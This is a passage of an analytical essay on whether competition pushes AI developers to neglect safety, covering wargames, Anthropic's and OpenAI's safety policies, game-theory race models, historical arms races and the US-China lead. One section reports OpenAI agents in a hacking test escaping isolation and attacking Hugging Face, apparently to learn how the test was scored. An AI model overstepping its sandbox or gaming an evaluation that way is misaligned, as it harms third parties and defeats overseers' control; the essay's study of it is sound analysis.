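But the design may have produced much of this behaviour. The rules define how a team can win, and players usually try to win. The game also ends, so a team that waits on the last turn may never get another chance to deploy, whereas a real company that waits six months still exists afterwards. The designers deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, and they wanted to teach players about catastrophic risks.

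The three facilitators also helped design the game, judged the results of the players' actions, and co-wrote the analysis. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, so their account of the others relies largely on memory. Players mostly came from Europe and North America and had to guess how Chinese leaders would behave. Many had probably read that AI races make companies careless, and may have acted out what they had read.

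Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. Their games help identify ways well-meaning people might neglect safety, such as leaving it until the end or hoping that someone else will pay for it, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens outside the game. Like the experiment, the games had no version without rivals for comparison.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

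No one can rerun a real company's decision without its rivals, so outsiders have to judge the effect of competition from what the company did, what it wrote at the time, and what insiders say about its reasons.

The clearest case is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which Amodei had used as his main example of how the company encourages others to be careful. The first version, from September 2023, set precautions for each of several levels of danger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the policy as saying that Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

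Anthropic removed this promise on 24 February 2026. When it announced the new version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes regular risk reports, outside reviews and recommendations for the whole industry. It also has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remained in the 8 July version.

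The company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. A board member gave a different reason, saying the company needed to respond flexibly instead of binding itself in advance.

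Anthropic's admission that competition helped change its policy is good evidence, because the company had little to gain by making it, but it isn't conclusive. A company that wants to keep growing may find it easier to blame its rivals than its own ambitions, and Anthropic might have wanted more flexibility even without rivals. Removing a promise also doesn't prove that the company took more risk. Showing that competition had made Anthropic's models less safe would require identifying a model that the old policy would have stopped and the new one allowed.

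### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI has planned for competitive pressure. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which precautions a model needs before the company can release it or, for the most dangerous capabilities, continue developing it. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it might adjust these requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to this line.

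OpenAI said that before using the clause, it would make sure the risks had really changed and that its adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce any adjustment publicly and to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Outsiders should therefore be able to find out if OpenAI uses the clause, as long as it keeps its word.

There is a sensible argument for the clause when the danger is misuse. If criminals can already get help with an attack from a rival's unprotected model, blocking the same help in OpenAI's model may annoy honest users without stopping many criminals. The argument fails when the danger is that a developer loses control of its own system. If two systems each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 19%, so one developer's carelessness doesn't excuse another's.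 If every company adopted such a clause, one reckless release could weaken safeguards across the industry.

The clause was apparently still in force in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, applied the framework to the company's newest model and linked to the 2025 announcement. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework, parts of which date from 2023. The rewrite could still remove the clause.

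The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its standards and wanted permission to respond, but not that OpenAI has lowered them.

### Less time for testing

The Decoder notes that the 2025 framework came out shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. According to the Financial Times, some testers got only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4, and people familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. If they were right, this is close to what the race models describe.

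There are other possible explanations for the shorter testing time. OpenAI said that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it was building automated tests to keep up. A model that differs only slightly from its predecessor may need less testing, and software can run some tests faster than people can. The number of days therefore isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI was less careful. It would help to know which tests the company dropped, and whether testers found dangerous behaviour after release that they would have caught with more time.

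People who seem to have been well placed to know allege that competition was a cause here, but the public can't see the schedules or the discussions that led to them.

### People who resigned

Some people who left OpenAI made similar complaints. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, announced his departure in January 2025 and called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble". He argued that even a company that wanted to be responsible would feel pressure to speed up if others cut corners.

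Only Adler's statement is mainly about competition. A company could neglect safety in favor of attractive products even without rivals, because it would still want more customers. Leike's complaint is therefore better evidence that OpenAI was hasty than that rivals caused the haste.

Resignations also give a one-sided picture, because employees who are satisfied with their company's precautions have no reason to leave in protest. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 with similar concerns, but then started a company that benefits when people distrust OpenAI. But staff who resign often give up valuable shares and good jobs, so their statements are worth taking seriously as evidence of how a company works, even though they can't show what it would have done without competitors.

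### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, were taking part in a test of their hacking abilities and were supposed to be isolated from the outside world. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

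OpenAI attributed the incident to precautions that had not kept up with its models. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the incident made the company realise its safety assumptions were too weak. OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its test systems and extended its monitoring, which should now raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

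Neither explanation mentions a rival. Competition might still have contributed, since a company in a hurry may test its agents before it has built a secure place to test them. But a company with no rivals could make the same mistake if it underestimated what its agents could do. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic later found that its own models had also breached real systems during tests. This doesn't help separate the two possible causes, because both companies face competition and both find it hard to predict what new models will do. The incident is consistent with harmful competition but isn't evidence that competition caused it.

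### When caution pays, or happens anyway

Competition can also push companies towards safety, because customers want AI systems that behave reliably. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026 while presenting itself as a careful developer.

However, the market rewards only some kinds of caution. The Hugging Face attack involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, and the victim was another company. If OpenAI had spent more on preventing such an attack, its customers might never have noticed. Competition for customers gives a company little reason to protect people who aren't its customers, unless an accident becomes public and damages its reputation.

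Companies have also accepted delays for the sake of safety while competing hard. Anthropic, for example, delayed its first model in 2022. In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't yet say whether its model Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. But it paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test Astra before release.

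*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced that month uses about 20% extra computing power. That expense will continue, and it is high for a company whose rivals want the same chips. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff whose training runs fell short of the new requirements would have to wait as long as it took to meet them.

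These decisions are evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, in which a company drops any precaution that slows it down. They also suggest that written policies can influence decisions, because OpenAI acted on a threshold it had set for itself before it knew whether Astra had crossed it. But OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing public failure, and another would have been very damaging. And although its precautions were substantial, it might have taken more of them, or waited longer, without rivals.

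### How to tell rivals' influence from ordinary haste

Developers have many reasons to hurry besides rivals. Investors want revenue, researchers want to see their work in use, and executives may believe that delay leads to deaths. Outsiders could work out how much difference rivals make only if they knew when a company finished training each model, how long it had planned to test it, how long it actually tested it, and what it knew about its rivals' plans at the time.

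In an invented example, a company normally tests a new model for 30 days, but for only 18 when a rival has just released a better one. Competition could explain the shorter tests, but so could something that hurried both companies, such as a delivery of new chips that let them finish training early. An unexpected event that affected only the rival would help to separate these explanations. If a fire at the rival's data centre delayed its next model, and the first company then gave its own testers more time, pressure from the rival was probably the reason for the shorter tests.

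Researchers could also compare how long the same company tests its different products. Impatience should shorten tests for all of them, while competition should mainly shorten tests for those with close rivals. The comparison would be fair only if the products were about equally dangerous and equally hard to test.

Private messages from the time of a decision are usually better evidence than explanations given later. In 2016, Musk warned that DeepMind would beat OpenAI unless OpenAI raised its pay offers. His message is convincing evidence that a rival affected those offers, because he was trying to persuade colleagues rather than the public. Similar messages about testing schedules could show that rivals affected safety decisions too. Companies could reduce the need for private messages as evidence by publishing a testing plan before they train a model, and then explaining any tests they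 shorten or skip.

New experiments could fill the largest gap in the existing ones by randomly assigning some players to develop the technology alone, with the same rewards and risks, to see whether they make fewer unsafe moves. Other players could face a computer that chooses its moves at random, which would show whether a rival's unsafe move causes an unsafe reply. Another version could let one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings. *Intelligence Rising* could also be run without telling teams when it will end, and with judges who didn't help design the game.

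Even a rough measurement of how strongly companies respond to the contest for a prize would be useful for the models. Gan, for example, had to assume a figure. Records of testing times before and after a rival's unexpected delay could provide an observed one.

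## When mutual restraint is stable: what the models say

Whether two developers could voluntarily keep to a slower pace depends on which game they are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by going fast, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each prefers to be careful if the other is careful too. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but either can leave his post to catch a hare alone.

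### How risk changes the game

Suppose that without any danger, the payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma: 3 each if both developers are careful, 2 each if both are fast, and 4 for a fast developer whose careful rival gets 1. Now suppose each developer that goes fast has an independent chance p of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A fast developer facing a careful one then gets 4(1 − p) on average. Two fast developers get 2(1 − p)² each, because either could cause the disaster. These are A's average payoffs:

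| | p = 10% | p = 40% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both careful** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **A fast, B careful** | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| **A careful, B fast** | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Both fast** | 1.62 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

At 10%, A still does better by going fast, whatever B does. At 40%, A does better by being careful if B is careful (3 against 2.4) but by going fast if B is fast (0.72 against 0.6), which makes the game a stag hunt. At 60%, A does better by being careful, whatever B does. The game changes at 25% and again at 50%. The forum essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* has sliders that let readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom, which makes sense because the result depends so much on that number.

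The result at 60% holds only if a second fast developer adds to the danger. If one fast developer already created all the risk, A would get 0.8 by going fast too and 0.4 by holding back. A would then go fast against a fast rival at any risk below 100%.

### If the rival will deploy anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, is the most pessimistic of the recent models. Two players compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, in the simplest version, takes the whole value V if the system is aligned, which happens with probability π. If it isn't aligned, both players lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

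first player: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second player: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose π is 50%, V is 100, I is 10 and D is 300. The first player expects −110 and the second −150, so deploying is a large expected loss but still better than waiting for the rival to deploy. If D rises to 3,000, the payoffs fall to −1,460 and −1,500, and going first is still better by 40. Tan calls the range of values in which players deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from a V of 20 to 320 when D is 300, and from 20 to 3,020 when D is 3,000. The region widens because a larger D makes deployment a loss at more values of V without giving either player a reason to wait.

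A player that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. This trust raises the value of going first by D times the difference between the two chances of alignment. If a developer puts its own chance at 60% and its rival's at 50%, the increase is 30 when D is 300 and 300 when D is 3,000, so the developers most afraid of disaster may hurry most. A developer that thought itself less careful than its rival would have less reason to go first, and would let the rival do so if D were large enough, but few developers seem to think that of themselves.

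Tan's result depends on leaving out the case where both players wait. If neither deployed, each would get 0 in the example, which is far better than −110. Tan assumes that the race has already started and that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't, so he considers only the cases in the first table where B is fast. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive. When he gives waiting a payoff of zero, a larger disaster does deter a first strike. He also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose before the race begins. Restraint becomes stable in that model once the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first.

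The model is convincing about a player that is sure its rival is about to deploy. It is less informative about players with years to decide, because Tan compares payoffs at a single moment and leaves the best time to deploy for later research. The model also supports sharing the prize. If the second player expected 40% of V from an aligned system, both players in the example would expect a payoff of −130, and neither would gain by going first.

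### If both states can pause

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, its AI has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. A state that pauses takes full precautions and might still win. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and both states lose C if there is a disaster.

Consider two evenly matched states that get nothing from losing (W = 1), with luck playing a small part. In the version with the least luck that Roussel and colleagues plot, a state that races beats a pausing rival about 82% of the time. Their formulas then give these results:

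- If C is below 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the "Trust" world.
- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

These costs are easier to interpret when converted to enmity, e, which in this model is W/(1 + C). The thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 correspond to enmities of about 0.39 and 0.10. Two states can keep to a mutual pause only if each sees the other's success as less than about 39% as bad as disaster. People who think a rival's success would be as bad as extinction far exceed that limit.

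The danger of racing matters just as much. If racing brought the same gain in speed with only a 5% risk of disaster, e would have to be below 0.13 for a pause to hold. If the risk were 39%, a pause could hold even when e was 1.

This stability arises partly because the model gives states only two choices. A state that breaks the pause accepts the full 15% risk, which discourages cheating. If it could instead cut its precautions by a tiny amount, it would benefit from doing so under the same formulas whenever e was above 0.2. An agreement to stop altogether may therefore be easier to keep than an agreement to be somewhat more careful, provided that small violations are hard to hide.

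A lead can create a different problem, where only the leader pauses. Suppose one state is ahead by slightly more than its rival could gain by racing. If both pause, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning, but racing while the leader pauses raises this to 38%. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the laggard races, and the leader still pauses because it fears disaster. Above 3.6, both pause.

A pause is also easier to sustain when luck matters more. If chance matters twice as much, evenly matched states can sustain a pause when C is only 0.8. Roussel and colleagues describe this role of chance as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the two states always wins in their equations, so they are really varying how much a head start or a burst of speed counts.

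They think governments' perception of C is rising, and cite open letters, international summits and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. These show growing concern about AI, but in the model a government's choice depends on how bad it thinks disaster would be compared with losing the race, so a leader who becomes more afraid of both may be no more willing to pause.

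### If each firm can respond to the other

States and companies can also change course when they see what a rival is doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to the usual prisoner's dilemma partly because racing makes it more likely that an opponent will race too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, builds such responses into a model of two profit-seeking firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between a pause and full speed. The level of capability that people can handle safely rises at a fixed speed g, which is a fraction of full speed. While the leading firm is above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

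A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Two firms that race instead of keeping to the safe level gain extra profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), and both prefer racing if the risk of disaster is lower than this. If its rival will race regardless, a firm that slows to the safe level gives up growth of (1 − g)α, because its own progress slows and its rival's does not. If the risk is higher than (1 − g)α, even a firm with a reckless rival gains by slowing down for a while, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

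In an invented example, a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. The safe level rises at half of full speed, and the risk is the same at any level above it. If that risk is below about 5% a year, both firms race. Above about 10%, constant racing can't last, and keeping to the safe level is an equilibrium. Between 5% and 10%, the firms may do either, as in a stag hunt.

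"Low risk" in this model means low compared with the growth in profits. The firms in the example would race at a 4% annual risk of disaster, because they count only their own losses. People outside the firms might find that risk intolerable.

Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If the safe level rose at 80% of full speed, the two thresholds in the example would fall to about 2% and 4%, because a firm would gain less by exceeding that level. Restraint is harder to start once firms are far above the safe level, because systems that are already too capable remain dangerous during a pause. These firms would have to give up growth for a long time while still facing the risk, so they may prefer to keep racing.

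### What verification has to achieve

In the middle range, each firm keeps to the safe level because it expects the other to start racing if it cheats. This threat works only if the other firm finds out, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between a firm's internal progress and the moment its rival can see it. A firm that cheats can use the delay to build a lead, and its rival then responds too late to erase it.

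The higher the risk, the longer an agreement can survive a delay in detecting cheating. Suppose the firms in the example also discount future profits at 15% a year. At a risk of 5.5% a year, restraint survives only if firms discover cheating within about a year. At 7.5%, it survives a delay of about six years. Below 5%, even perfect verification wouldn't help, because both firms would rather race. Above 10%, restraint can survive any delay. Verification matters most when the danger is large enough for restraint to benefit both firms but too small to deter a firm from cheating unseen.

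Good verification also doesn't guarantee restraint. In this version of the model, it remains an equilibrium for both firms to race if there is any delay at all, so firms that distrust each other may never start to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside group such as METR track their internal research. The group would need to see unreleased models, because a firm could otherwise keep its public products at the agreed level while racing in private. In the model, a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. But real developers use unreleased models to speed up their own research, so a cheat could build a larger lead during the same delay. The real limit on delay may therefore be much shorter than in these examples. Unreleased systems can also do harm, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

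### More firms and a larger prize

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. In this model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm has more rivals to worry about, a larger share of resources goes to speed, and the danger rises.

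Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. This is close to Tan's reasoning, but these firms can influence one another. If one credibly commits to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off.

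The critical size also affects whether a regulator should restrict computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can lower or raise the risk of doom depending on whether the market is below or above the critical size. When there are few firms, they may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to make the race safer, so a limit on computing power could do harm.

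Gan measures how much safer a month's delay has to make the industry before labs will accept it. Each of three labs competing for a commercial prize chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. In Gan's main scenario, a common rule that serves all three labs would accept another month of delay if it lowered their cumulative risk by at least 0.25 percentage points, approximately. A lab in the race requires about 8.3 points, which Gan divides into three parts:

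| Reason to refuse a month's delay | Risk reduction required |
|---|---|
| **Profits arrive later** | 0.25 points |
| **The lab counts only a third of the risk it creates** | 0.5 points |
| **The lab may lose the prize to a rival** | 7.5 points |

The contest for the prize is by far the largest part, though Gan set its strength so that the labs would race at an assumed speed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53% with two labs and rises to 81% with four. Unlike Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan assumes that every new lab brings its own computing power, so the two models reach similar conclusions about the number of firms in different ways.

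A common rule would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 6%, or 4% if it also made labs spend 25% of their computing power on safety. If only one lab slowed to the pace of the common rule, the others would cut the share of their computing power spent on research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule.

Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit speed, so each lab would still gain as much by speeding up, and Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race. Gan also argues that a voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't hold. This second conclusion is less secure, because the labs in the model choose one pace for the whole race and can't respond if another lab breaks its promise. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's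 model can respond, so they can sometimes restrain each other without a regulator.

### Which model fits the real race

The models differ mainly in what happens when one side waits. Tan assumes that the rival deploys, while in Gan's model the labs slow down only partway. Roussel and colleagues let the rival pause at the same time, and Fudenberg and Koh let it watch and then decide. A developer that believes its rival can't or won't stop should expect something like Tan's result, even if it greatly fears disaster. If the rival would stop too, that fear can sustain an agreement.

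The probability of disaster is the most important number and the hardest to measure. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Gan uses 75% and 25%, and cites surveys of researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. The game in the first table would be a prisoner's dilemma at the low end of this range and one in which everyone should be careful at the high end. Tests showing how often current alignment methods fail, and whether the failures become worse as models improve, would help narrow the range.

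Competitors act on their own estimates, so evidence that convinces only one of them may achieve little. Suppose that in the first table A thinks p is 10% and B thinks it is 40%. A will go fast whatever B does. B would prefer mutual restraint, but it does better going fast if A does, so both race. The game becomes a stag hunt only if both sides believe the danger is high and each knows that the other believes it.

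The importance of a lead depends on how much time a laggard could gain by skipping precautions. If skipping safety tests saves two months, a rival one month behind has a much better chance of overtaking than a rival a year behind. Developers could estimate the time saved by recording how long each precaution delays a model. Outsiders would also need to know how capable the unreleased models are.

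The delay in verification is easier to measure. An inspector could record when a developer's internal model first passed an agreed capability level and when its rivals learned of it. A developer that cheats has little time to build a lead if rivals usually learn within weeks. If they learn only when the model is released, the developer could be months ahead before anyone responds, and an agreement that depends on their response is much less likely to hold.

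## Would real rivals slow down if the leader did?

In the models of restraint, the outcome depends mostly on what a rival does when one side waits, which real leaders have to guess. Twice in the twentieth century, Americans rushed to build a highly destructive weapon because they thought an enemy was ahead, but the enemy had given up in one case and barely started in the other. Another time, the United States stopped developing a weapon and its rival sped up.

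### The German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American atomic programme. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and Szilard feared Hitler would get a bomb first. Roosevelt approved the work in October 1941. In its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP.

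In June 1942, about eight months after Roosevelt decided to pursue an atomic bomb, Hitler decided against trying to build one (Belfield, 2022, *Are you really in a race?*). His armaments minister and the physicists expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist on the German programme, also couldn't guarantee that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

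The Americans didn't find this out until late 1944. Joseph Rotblat heard it from a British colleague and was the only scientist to resign. Officials threatened to deport him if he told the others why. Work continued at full speed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. By then the war with Japan had given the project a new purpose.

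The Manhattan Project also helped create a real rival. The Soviet Union had no serious atomic programme during the war, but its spies took enough from the American one for Soviet scientists to test a bomb in 1949. Belfield thinks the American effort may have brought nuclear weapons forward by ten years. That figure is a guess, since nobody knows what governments would have funded in peacetime.

Szilard may still have been right in 1939. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), a shorter account of the same history, calls the scientists "surely right" to push for the project in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany's. One reader of Belfield's essay objected that it relied on hindsight, since American delay might have let Hitler dominate Europe permanently if he had been building a bomb. Belfield agrees that the decision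 to start was defensible, but he is more troubled by how little difference the truth about Germany's project made once it came out.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. In November the Gaither Report warned President Eisenhower of a "missile gap". By the summer of 1958, the US Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviets might have several hundred of these missiles as early as 1959, and thousands in the 1960s. A force that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

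Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. He worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem and didn't join RAND's generous pension plan, because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect.

In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, a tenth of the American one. Ellsberg saw that this was evidence of Soviet intentions as well as numbers. The Soviets could have built many more missiles in the three years since their first test, the only years in which a surprise attack might have disarmed the United States. They had not, which was hard to reconcile with a plan for world conquest.

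Secrecy had helped the mistaken belief in a missile gap persist. The Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but officials sidelined their objections, and the government then classified the new estimate above top secret. The United States also didn't slow its missile-building. Belfield estimates that the scare brought intercontinental missiles forward by about five years.

Even correcting the mistake caused trouble. In October 1961 a senior American official, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States knew it was ahead. Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and he took the speech as a deliberate humiliation. Nine days later the Soviets set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. Belfield describes the test as a response, although a bomb that size must have taken much longer than nine days to prepare.

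### When the fear was right

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but the Soviets secretly expanded their programme. In 1974 they set up Biopreparat, an agency that looked civilian and employed tens of thousands of people. The West didn't learn its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

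Belfield counts this as another mistaken race, in which the Soviets were the mistaken side. They believed the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat too. Nixon's restraint was real, public and complete, but the treaty had no inspections, so Soviet leaders who distrusted him could not find out they were wrong. The Soviet programme also had a large bureaucracy that wanted to keep growing.

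The Soviet case is the closest of these to the AI question, because the leader did stop. It is also discouraging, though the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that stopped work on superintelligence might have no comparable deterrent if its rival cheated.

These examples can't show which mistake is more common. One reader complained that Belfield had chosen cases that supported his warning and only briefly mentioned others, such as the American belief that the Soviets would take ten years to build an atomic bomb, when they took four. Belfield replied that he had meant to tell a cautionary tale, not to count cases. He wants people to check that a rival is racing before they start racing themselves.

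Checking a rival's progress may be harder for AI than for missiles, because satellites can photograph a missile site but not a model's abilities. The Bulletin cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who thinks that countries could easily fake advances in AI and that others might then spend heavily trying to match them.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues say it is "far from clear" that China and the United States are racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they say China doesn't talk or act in public as if it were trying to get there first. They add that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from American technology companies, and that groups with inside knowledge and a financial interest have exaggerated foreign threats before.

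The United States hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Others see the contest very differently. The political scientist Graham Allison puts AI at the centre of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen", a contest between a rising power and an established one like the one Thucydides described in ancient Greece. Amodei refuses to let authoritarian states build AI first, so he assumes that they might. Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

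But Allison's claim is about rivalry in AI generally, and a country can compete hard in AI without trying to build a superintelligence. Public silence is also weak evidence, because a government would keep quiet about a secret project. Belfield suggests looking at things that are harder to hide, such as where the chips are, how much the government is spending, and whether top researchers have stopped publishing. By these tests, China doesn't seem to be making an all-out attempt to build superintelligence. Its companies have far less computing power than American ones, and many of them publish their models for anyone to download. China could change course quickly, and Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race might prompt it to.

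### How far behind China is

A slower America might easily keep its lead if China isn't racing. If China is racing, the effect on that lead depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American ones. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, estimated in December 2026 that China was about 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work.

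The smaller figure comes largely from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch compares when American and Chinese companies released models of similar ability, and finds an average gap of about seven months.

The larger figure starts from computing power. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how models have improved with computing power, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation (training on American models' answers). That leaves 6.5 months, close to the gap Epoch observed.

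ChinaTalk compares following the leading AI developer to cycling, where a rider just behind the leader meets less wind. A follower can distill the leader's models, use methods that others have already shown to work, buy last season's training data at a fraction of the original price, or steal secrets.

The weakest part of the estimate is its explanation for the missing 6.5 months. Chinese companies are closer to the lead than their chips would predict, but that could be because they use chips more efficiently. If so, they would lose little from an American slowdown. ChinaTalk doubts that efficiency is the reason, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and should find more improvements, and because efficient Chinese methods spread to American companies too. But IFP had little evidence for its estimate of the effect of distillation, and it relied partly on experiments with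 a single model, DeepSeek's R1.

Release dates may also understate the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the lead for this. But the lead is smaller than average in some fields. Chinese companies have copied most in coding, which matters most for AI that improves itself. Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models in a campaign aimed at software engineering and other long tasks.

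American companies are trying to stop distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers can collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. Chinese resellers already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Customers who use Claude to write software can also still see its code and the steps it takes, which is enough to train another model on.

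### What a slowdown would do to the lead

ChinaTalk considers two ways for the United States to slow down. In one, the government limits companies' access to resources such as computing power or AI researchers. In the other, companies keep building but wait longer to release finished models.

Restrictions on computing power would shrink the lead less than they might seem to, because each step forward takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one took. A factor of 16 is four doublings, each worth about 3.25 months if all are worth the same amount of time. The next table uses that assumption to estimate how the lead would shrink if American companies gave up part of their computing power. The last column assumes that Chinese companies keep winning back half of whatever lead the chips would give.

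| US computing power compared with China's | Lead without copying | Lead with copying |
|---|---|---|
| **16 times (now)** | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| **8 times (half given up)** | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| **4 times (three quarters given up)** | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |

These calculations are rough, and they would be wrong if China bought many more chips or if self-improving AI turned a small lead into a large one. But they support ChinaTalk's view that restrictions would shrink the American lead without eliminating it.

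Delaying releases might not shrink the American lead. If learning from American models saves China six months, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies have to learn from models that are about six months older. The gap between the best American and Chinese systems then stays about the same or even grows. However, delaying releases doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside American companies, so it does little to reduce the danger of AI that builds its successors in private.

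Chinese companies would slow down in this case because they had less to copy, not because they chose to, and they would speed up again as soon as they found another source of ideas or chips. An American government could therefore slow development somewhat without China's agreement, but it couldn't count on China staying slow during a long or complete halt. Mowshowitz and Amodei both think the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and both also want tighter chip controls.

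### The first calls to slow down

American companies can't count on the same protection from each other, because they have similar chips and are only months apart. The events of 2026 are a first test of how they respond when one of them calls for restraint.

In July, before their employers had spoken up, staff at the leading companies signed an open letter asking for government help to slow AI development, but the letter didn't commit anyone to anything.

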